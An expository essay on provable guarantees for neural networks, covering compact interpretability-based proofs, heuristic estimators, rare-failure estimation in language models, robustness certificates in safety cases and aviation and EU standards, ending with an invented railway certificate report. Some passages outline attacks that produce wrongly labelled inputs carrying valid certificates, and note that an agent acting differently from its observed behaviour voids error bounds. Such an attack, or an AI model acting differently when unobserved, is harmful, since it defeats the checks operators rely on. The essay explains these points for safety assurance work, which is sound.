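In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

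Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken idea about how the network works can make the bound weaker but not false. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program.

The simplest program runs the network on every possible list, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. Each number added to the list means 64 times as many lists to check, so the method soon becomes impractical.

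Shorter proofs rely on mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from the weights what algorithm a network has learned. These networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 230,000 times as much attention as 40.

Attention also allows a large saving. Apart from a common positive factor, a wrong answer's lead over the right one is a sum with one term for each number in the list. In the list (20, 35, 60, 12), replacing both the 20 and the 35 with whichever has the more harmful term can only increase that lead. If the network is right on (20, 20, 60, 12) and on (35, 35, 60, 12), it is therefore right on the original list. Checking lists with at most three different numbers is enough to cover the rest. (The full proof also allows for the order of the numbers,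 which hardly matters in these networks.)

Still shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately to avoid going through all the combinations of three numbers. But the worst cases for different parts can contradict each other. For example, if one part contributes 10y and another −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1, the true minimum of the sum is −1. The separate minima are 0 (at y = 0) and −11 (at y = 1), which give a bound of −11. Gross and colleagues move the second part's average over z, which is −10y, into the first part. The first part is then always 0 and the second is z, so the bound is exactly −1.

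| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Separate bounds, with averages moved | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Separate bounds, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |

Random testing is better for measuring only overall accuracy. Testing a thousand random lists would usually show, with 95% confidence, that one of these networks is over 99% accurate. The proof adds certainty about every list it counts, however that list is chosen. But the 95.3% bound leaves about 790,000 lists uncovered, while a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. To bound rare failures, a proof would need a bound much closer to 100%.

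### Why the errors compound

The attention scores in these networks come from a product of several matrices. The largest component of the product is about 620 times the size of the next, so dropping the others causes little error. But computing the product is one of the computations that a short proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

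A hundred errors of ±0.01 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for a total of 1. If each of four layers introduces a tenfold overestimate like this, the final bound is 10,000 times the typical error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, met the same problem in a single layer. Their network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. They found that its neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. From the weights alone, they bounded the relative error of this approximation at 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency of the curve. The actual error was 3% to 5%. The bounds were loose because they had no quick way to account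 for errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling.

A proof also depends on an accurate account of how the network works. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. They built an idealised version of each network, ran it once to find its margin, and bounded how far the real logits could differ from the ideal ones. The real network must be right wherever the ideal margin exceeds that bound.

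The guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that matched their explanation and 50.4% for all 100. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% every time. The proof took 0.75 seconds and checking every input took 2.20 seconds, so the proof saved little time in practice. At this scale the method is more useful for testing explanations, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it.

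In all this work, people had to devise a proof strategy for each type of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets out a way to automate the step. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the first one's internal values, at many layers at once, as combinations of a few features. If a layer has Lipschitz constant K, the error of this description satisfies

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error.

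If K = 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 102. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds inside single layers but not for the whole model.

*BlockCert* (2025) applies a similar formula to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. A computer can check the proof of the formula, but the error for each block of layers is measured on test prompts, so the paper claims no guarantee for all inputs.

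A narrower property may be easier to prove. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm that can prove that a particular prompt "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that no added text up to a set length can change its output. The paper tests the algorithm on a one-layer transformer.

### Heuristic arguments

If worst-case allowances are the obstacle, one option is to replace the proof with an estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. The estimator presumes that two quantities are unrelated unless an argument shows otherwise, and further arguments can change its guess.

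In the small network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], each ReLU is active half the time. The presumption of independence gives an estimate that both are active a quarter of the time. If we then account for the fact that both depend on x, the estimate drops to zero. Interval bounds also ignore this dependence, but they have to assume the worst case. For the hundred small errors above, the presumption gives a typical total of 0.1, compared with a worst-case allowance of 1.

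The estimate can be too high or too low, with no bound on the error. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any estimator can accept all the intuitively valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. This open question would matter in an audit, because a developer could submit only the arguments that lower the estimated failure rate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

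The approach has worked well on random networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any inputs. Their method uses the mean, variance and finer statistics of the values at each layer to estimate those at the next. For example, if a ReLU's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output has a mean of about 0.40. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

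The method did especially well on rare events, such as an output passing a high threshold. For probabilities near two in a million, its relative error was under 30% when it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling with the same amount of computation would give an estimate of zero about 99% of the time.

These networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues expect to need the training history or some other record of how the weights were selected. If they are right, an outsider with only the final weights could not make the estimate.

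### Estimating rare outputs of language models

For trained language models, the more developed methods still use samples but steer them towards failures. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the event is common and gives each hit a smaller weight to compensate. For example, a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 about three times in 10 million. If the samples centre on 5 instead of 0, half of them exceed 5, and each of those gets a weight of less than four millionths. Ten thousand such samples estimate the probability with a standard error of about 2.4% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about six billion samples for the same precision.

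*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's ordinary outputs. Both methods estimate how often a small transformer ranks a given token first on inputs from a specified distribution. Averaged over eight distributions, importance sampling cut the error score by more than half compared with always guessing the same constant, while extrapolating with a Gaussian cut it by only about a tenth. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found strongly non-Gaussian distributions that make rare outcomes more likely, which suggests one reason to distrust such extrapolation.

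A newer method estimates a rare event's probability in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and writes each as a product of larger probabilities. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ might require passing nine score levels, each with probability 1/10 once the previous level has been passed. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the relative standard error would be roughly 30%. A billion ordinary samples would produce the event once on average.

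Whole answers are harder, because a failure may develop over hundreds of tokens. The ideal guide would be the probability that the failure will eventually occur, given the text so far. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this probability is the number we want to estimate. Practical methods therefore need an imperfect guide.

None of these estimates is a certificate. If the steered samples miss an important kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error may not show in the results. The 3/n bound is far weaker, but it remains valid even if nobody knows how the model might fail.

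### The case for guaranteed safety, and the objections

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do. It proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. For a system that runs a power grid, the world model might be the equations for current flow, and the specification might set a load limit for each line. The verifier would then prove that no command pushes a line over its limit. The 3/n rule is a strong reason to attempt such proofs, because it implies that no feasible amount of testing can establish a one-in-a-billion failure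 rate.

Critics doubt that anyone can specify "give no dangerous advice" as exactly as "output the largest number", and a proof about a crude substitute may miss most of the harm. Supporters can reply that partial specifications are still useful. For example, it is easy to state the rule that a program never writes outside one folder, and proving that the program obeys it rules out some harms completely. This reply works for harms that pass through a channel one can define, such as a file or a valve, but it is much weaker for persuasion or bad advice.

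In a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson stressed that proofs are about symbols, so their conclusions hold in the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that systems can learn such models with measurable error.

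Sampling again limits how well we can measure the error. If 300,000 observed steps show no serious error, the rate could still be one in 100,000 steps. An agent that takes 1,000 steps a day could then leave the range where the proof applies about once every hundred days. If the agent acts differently from whatever produced the observations, that bound no longer holds.

The objection about scale has the most direct evidence. Compact proofs have guaranteed the accuracy of whole networks only on toy tasks, and attempts on language models have produced no whole-model guarantee. One reply is to verify something other than the large network. *The Singapore Consensus* describes research on turning what a network has learned into formally verified code. Its example shows how far this might go: a physicist could program a rocket-steering method she had discovered, but not the method by which she recognises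 her mother. For tasks like recognising a face, the network has to stay in the system, and a proof about the surrounding code doesn't cover the network's mistakes.

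## Using a certificate in a safety or security case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A security case is the same kind of argument about deliberate attacks. A robustness certificate can support one step in either argument by showing that no change to the input below a stated size can alter a prediction. Other evidence must show that the prediction is correct and that the changes that occur in use will be that small.

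### Stable but wrong

*Position* gives an extreme example, a classifier that returns the same class for every input with 75% of the vote. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the classifier's certified accuracy would be only 10%. That figure exposes the problem, but calculating it requires labels. In service, the operator has no labels and sees only that every input gets a certificate.

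Ordinary classifiers also give certified wrong answers. Suppose a method certifies its predictions on 700 of 1,000 test images, and 660 of those predictions are correct. The certified accuracy is 66%. An operator who acts only on certified predictions needs to know what share of them are wrong, which here is 40 out of 700, or 5.7%. The operator cannot work this out from the certified accuracy alone.

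### Certificates for inputs that an attacker has already altered

The linear classifier from the opening section predicts class A at (1, 1), with an ℓ2 radius of 1. An attacker who moves the input a distance of 2 in the most damaging direction reaches (−0.2, −0.6), where the score is −5 and the prediction is B, again with a radius of 1. Both certificates are true, but the operator sees only the one for the altered point, and its disc doesn't contain the original input.

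If two inputs have different labels and certified radii R and R′, they lie at least R + R′ apart. Otherwise the classifier would have to give both labels to some point within both radii. The certificate for an altered input covers the original only if the original lies within the certified radius, and the certificate alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that this happens with photographs. They altered test images by more than the certified distance, using smooth changes that still looked natural, to make the classifier give a wrong label with a large certificate. The less constrained version of their attack succeeded on every test image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. The table gives the average certified radius before and after the attack.

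| Data set | σ | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper claims larger average radii for the altered images at every noise level, but on ImageNet this holds only at σ = 0.25. The attack tried only ten target classes there, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Deterministic certificates have the same weakness. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 33% of altered images got a wrong label and a certificate, while only 28% to 29% of natural images got the right label and a certificate.

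A change can be large in ℓ2 distance and still be hard to see. If a CIFAR-10 image has a certified radius of 0.47 and its altered version has a different label and a certified radius of 0.65, the two are at least 1.12 apart. A change of 1.12 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values shifts each by about five grey levels.

The guarantee never covered such inputs, and Ghiasi and colleagues accept that the certificates remain technically correct. A certificate is therefore no evidence that an input is untouched or that its label is right, though an operator would be tempted to use it that way. The security case then depends on a separate argument about how large the changes can be.

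That argument is sometimes easy to make. If a compression format guarantees an error of at most two grey levels per pixel, a certificate at 2/255 proves that compression cannot change the label. But someone who can upload any file can change pixels by more than two grey levels.

A certificate's guarantee works against an attacker with a known limit, as *Position* itself accepts. The paper therefore goes too far when it argues that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. A missing certificate is also weak evidence of an attack. With the CNN-7 network that has 66% certified accuracy at 2/255, about one in six unaltered images is correctly classified but gets no certificate.

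### Whether to publish the radii

Certificates can also help an attacker by showing which changes are too small to alter a model's label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this information in *Et Tu Certifications* to build an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters a certified model's label. They report that it produced such minimal adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, with a median change over 10% smaller. These results are consistent with a sound certificate, because every successful change lies outside the certified radius.

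Cullen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep radii and vote shares strictly confidential. This helps most when a service would otherwise return a radius with each answer. It helps much less against the attacker they studied, who can compute the model's gradients and knows at least roughly how much noise it uses, because someone with that much access can usually compute the radii too.

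Complete secrecy would also make an independent audit impossible. A reasonable compromise is to publish overall figures, such as certified accuracy, and show the results for individual inputs only to the auditor. The auditor can also use the same attack to measure how loose the certificates are.

### From the test set to new inputs

Any certificate an operator computes for a new input is valid, however unusual the input, but the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified may differ greatly from the test result. *Position* warns that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not transfer to other data, partly because these collections lack diversity. Even a radius of 2 means little unless the reader knows how far apart the images are, because every image might lie within 2 of its neighbours in one data set and none might in another.

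Certified accuracy does give a guarantee for one limited kind of shift. Suppose that each new input is a test-like input moved by at most ε, with its true label unchanged. Accuracy on the new inputs is then at least the certified accuracy at ε, apart from sampling error in the test. If only the average move ρ is known, at most a fraction ρ/ε of inputs can have moved by more than ε, so

accuracy after the shift ≥ certified accuracy at ε − ρ/ε.

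With 60% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and an average move of 0.05, accuracy stays at or above 50%.

The condition on labels is essential. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) claims a bound without it. The paper assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels stays fixed, and concludes that the expected loss rises by at most ρ times a Lipschitz constant. A constant classifier is a counterexample. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with true label A below 0.5 and B above, and let the classifier always answer A. Its error rate is 50% and its Lipschitz constant is 0, so the bound rules out any increase. If the inputs shift to between 0.5 and 1, the error rate rises to 100%. The proof compares the loss at two inputs as if they had the same label, but in this example the labels often differ.

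A new camera, a different hospital or snow can change inputs in ways that a small ρ does not cover. The network's weights contain no information about how likely such changes are, so the operator has to collect and label new data.

### Realistic changes to an image

Many changes that people would call trivial are far outside any certified radius. The largest ℓ2 radius that smoothing can certify at σ = 1 with 100,000 samples is 3.81, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by ten grey levels is an ℓ2 change of about 15. If the image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting the edge by one pixel changes 224 pixels from one extreme to the other in all three colours, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √672, or about 26.

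A useful certificate for rotation has to cover a range of angles, and it can be built from many small certificates. Suppose someone proves that rotating a particular photograph by up to 0.01° from any angle in the range moves it by less than 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. If copies rotated in steps of 0.02° all have the same label and a certified radius of at least 0.5, their certificates cover every angle in between. Covering the range from −5° to 5° would take 500 certificates.

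Camera movement is harder to certify against, because moving the camera sideways reveals surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show. Calculating the new image requires a model of the scene, so the certificate is only as reliable as that model.

### What aviation and AI standards ask for in 2026

Rules for aircraft software traditionally rely on measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that this measure is almost uninformative for a neural network, since a single test can exercise the whole network. Regulators therefore need other evidence, and certificates could supply some of it.

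The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks applicants to show robustness, including resilience to small input changes, and to give "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning limits on how much worse the model may do on new data. A certificate directly addresses small input changes but does not provide a generalization bound. EASA is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to meet these objectives, and has published results from MLEAP, a research project on what could count as compliance. EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. Comments closed on 12 August 2026.

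The joint standard that industry is waiting for, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. The August 2025 draft covers only models that are trained on labelled data and do not change in service, and it excludes functions at aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B. It also excludes information security, on which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report, so a certificate offered as protection against attackers would need support from elsewhere.

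Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. A certificate computed from the final weights is relevant to this concern because it is evidence about the deployed model. The FAA also lists "sensitivity", the change in output when the input changes, among the characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. A Lipschitz bound limits this change, but the applicant has to justify the limit, and low sensitivity doesn't make an output accurate.

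Outside aviation, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but does not require a mathematical proof. The European Commission had said the high-risk rules would start to apply on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

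For aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, but it had not appeared in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* by the end of May 2026.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard most closely related to certificates. It describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. A developer can cite it for the method of proof, but still has to explain why the property and the radius suit the system.

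### A filled-in report

A report of a certificate can start with the network, property, time limit, hardware and software versions, which Ladner and colleagues fix for the verification competition. A safety case also needs to justify the radius and state the certified errors and the limits of the claim.

The example below is for an imaginary railway company that uses a camera to classify track bolts as secure, loose or missing. All the figures are invented.

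| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Seven-layer convolutional network, version 4; file hash matches the deployed copy |
| Inputs | Grey-scale images of 64 × 64 pixels, values from 0 to 1 |
| Claim | For each image on the attached list, no change of up to 2/255 per value alters the predicted class |
| Reason for the radius | The camera's compression format guarantees an error of at most two grey levels per pixel |
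| Method | Certified training, then α,β-CROWN; version and settings attached |
| Computation | One run, up to 300 seconds per image, on a 24 GB GPU |
| Arithmetic | 32-bit in both verification and service; smallest proved margin 0.004, rounding allowance 0.0003 |
| Deployed system | Named processor and runtime version, one image at a time |
| Test set | 2,000 uncompressed images from two lines, March to June; none used for training or for choosing settings |
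| Verification results | 1,780 proofs, 90 counterexamples, 130 timeouts |
| Accuracy | 97.0% clean; 88.0% certified (1,760 images), ± 1.4 points |
| Certified errors | 20 of the 1,780 certified predictions |
| Missed faults | 9 of 240 loose or missing bolts labelled "secure", 3 of them with a certificate |
| Independent check | A second verifier on 200 of the proved images: 188 proofs, 12 timeouts, no contradictions |
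| Not covered | Rotation, camera movement, dirt, snow, other bolt types, deliberate alteration |
| Monitoring | Staff label 200 new images a week; no certificates for individual images in service |
| Valid until | Any change to the weights, runtime, processor, camera or compression |

If these proofs pass the checks in the auditor's checklist, the network will correctly label at least 1,760 of the 2,000 test images after compression. The true number is probably higher, because compression may never produce the changes in the 90 counterexamples and the network may be robust on some of the images that timed out. For new images, 88.0% is an estimate that assumes similar tracks, weather and cameras.

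The missed faults matter more for safety. The classifier missed nine of the 240 faulty bolts in the test, or 3.8%, and with so small a sample, the true rate could be about 6%. For three of the nine, the certificate proves that compression cannot correct the mistake. A larger certified radius would not help, so the company needs a better classifier or a second inspection.

If the company buys a camera whose compression can be wrong by three grey levels, the existing proofs don't cover all the errors it can make. The company would have to run the verifier again at 3/255 and should expect fewer certificates.
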